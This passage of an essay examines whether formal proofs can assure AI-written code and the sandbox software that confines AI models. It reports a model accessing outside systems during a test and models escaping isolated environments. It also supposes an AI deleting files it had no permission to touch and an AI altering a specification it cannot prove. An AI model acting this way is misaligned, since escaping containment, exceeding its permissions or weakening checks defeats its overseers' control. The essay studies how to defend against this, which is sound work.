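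Fermat's Last Theorem avoids this difficulty because its statement fits on one line. No positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anyone who knows the notation can confirm that the agents proved the right thing. A specification for a train or a medical device may be hundreds of pages long, and a single mistake in it can make a valid proof misleading.

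AI can also draft specifications, as it did in the incubator trial led by Collins Aerospace, but people still have to check that the drafts match what they intended.

### Proving code is different from proving the AI

A proof about a program is just as valid if an AI wrote the program. The person relying on the proof does not have to trust the AI, because an independent checker can confirm every step, but they do have to review the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. For the same reason, engineers should not let an AI that is failing to complete a proof change the specification without review.

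A proof that an AI's code is correct does not cover the AI's own behaviour. An AI could write a sorting program with a complete proof of correctness and then, on its next task, delete files it had no permission to touch. To rule that out by proof, engineers would have to prove something about the neural network itself, but the tools used on neural networks for aircraft can establish only narrow properties, such as how much a small change in the input can change the output.

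Both kinds of proof apply to the software that confines an AI. A model could write a more secure test environment for its successor, and engineers could accept the code because of its proof, even if they did not trust the model. They would still have to make sure that the specification covered every connection to the outside world and that the hardware behaved as assumed in the proof.

### The conditions for lasting proof

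Elsewhere, proof lasted where several favourable conditions held at once. One was a customer or authority that could both judge the evidence and reject the product. AI developers can judge and reject their own models, as OpenAI did with Astra, but they can also rewrite their own rules. Outside reviewers such as Barrett and colleagues have the expertise to judge the evidence but no power to reject a model. OpenAI plans to develop voluntary standards with other leading developers, "with or without government support". Industry also helped to write the avionics standards, but those have force because the authorities apply them.

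A second condition was a precise property that stayed the same when the product changed. Developers have no such property for a model's honesty. The property "nothing in this test environment can reach the internet" does meet the condition, because it is precise and applies equally well to the next model.

Proof also stayed in use where it replaced other work. Airbus, for example, would otherwise have had to pay for extensive unit tests. AI developers have more freedom to decide how much testing to do, so they may save less by using proof. A proof about a test environment could replace some attempts to break out of it, but the developer would still need to test how the model behaves.

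The consequences of finding a fault late give developers a stronger reason to consider proof. Updating a model can't undo a break-in at another company. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). OpenAI bore these consequences itself, as Intel did with the Pentium.

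Tools must also be able to repeat a proof after each change. AI agents may soon do this for ordinary software in days or less. But a new model has different weights, so a result about the old network no longer applies. A proof about the software around the model may need no change.

Finally, proof has to find serious faults that cheaper checks miss. The July incident involving Hugging Face is the closest parallel to the Pentium bug. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI concluded afterwards that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models, and responded with more monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A proof could have ruled out a flaw in the isolating software, but not a connection that someone had deliberately allowed. Like OpenAI, CrowdStrike tried cheaper repairs first. If models keep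 escaping from environments that passed testing, developers will have good reason to pay for proofs about those environments, long before they can prove much about the models inside.
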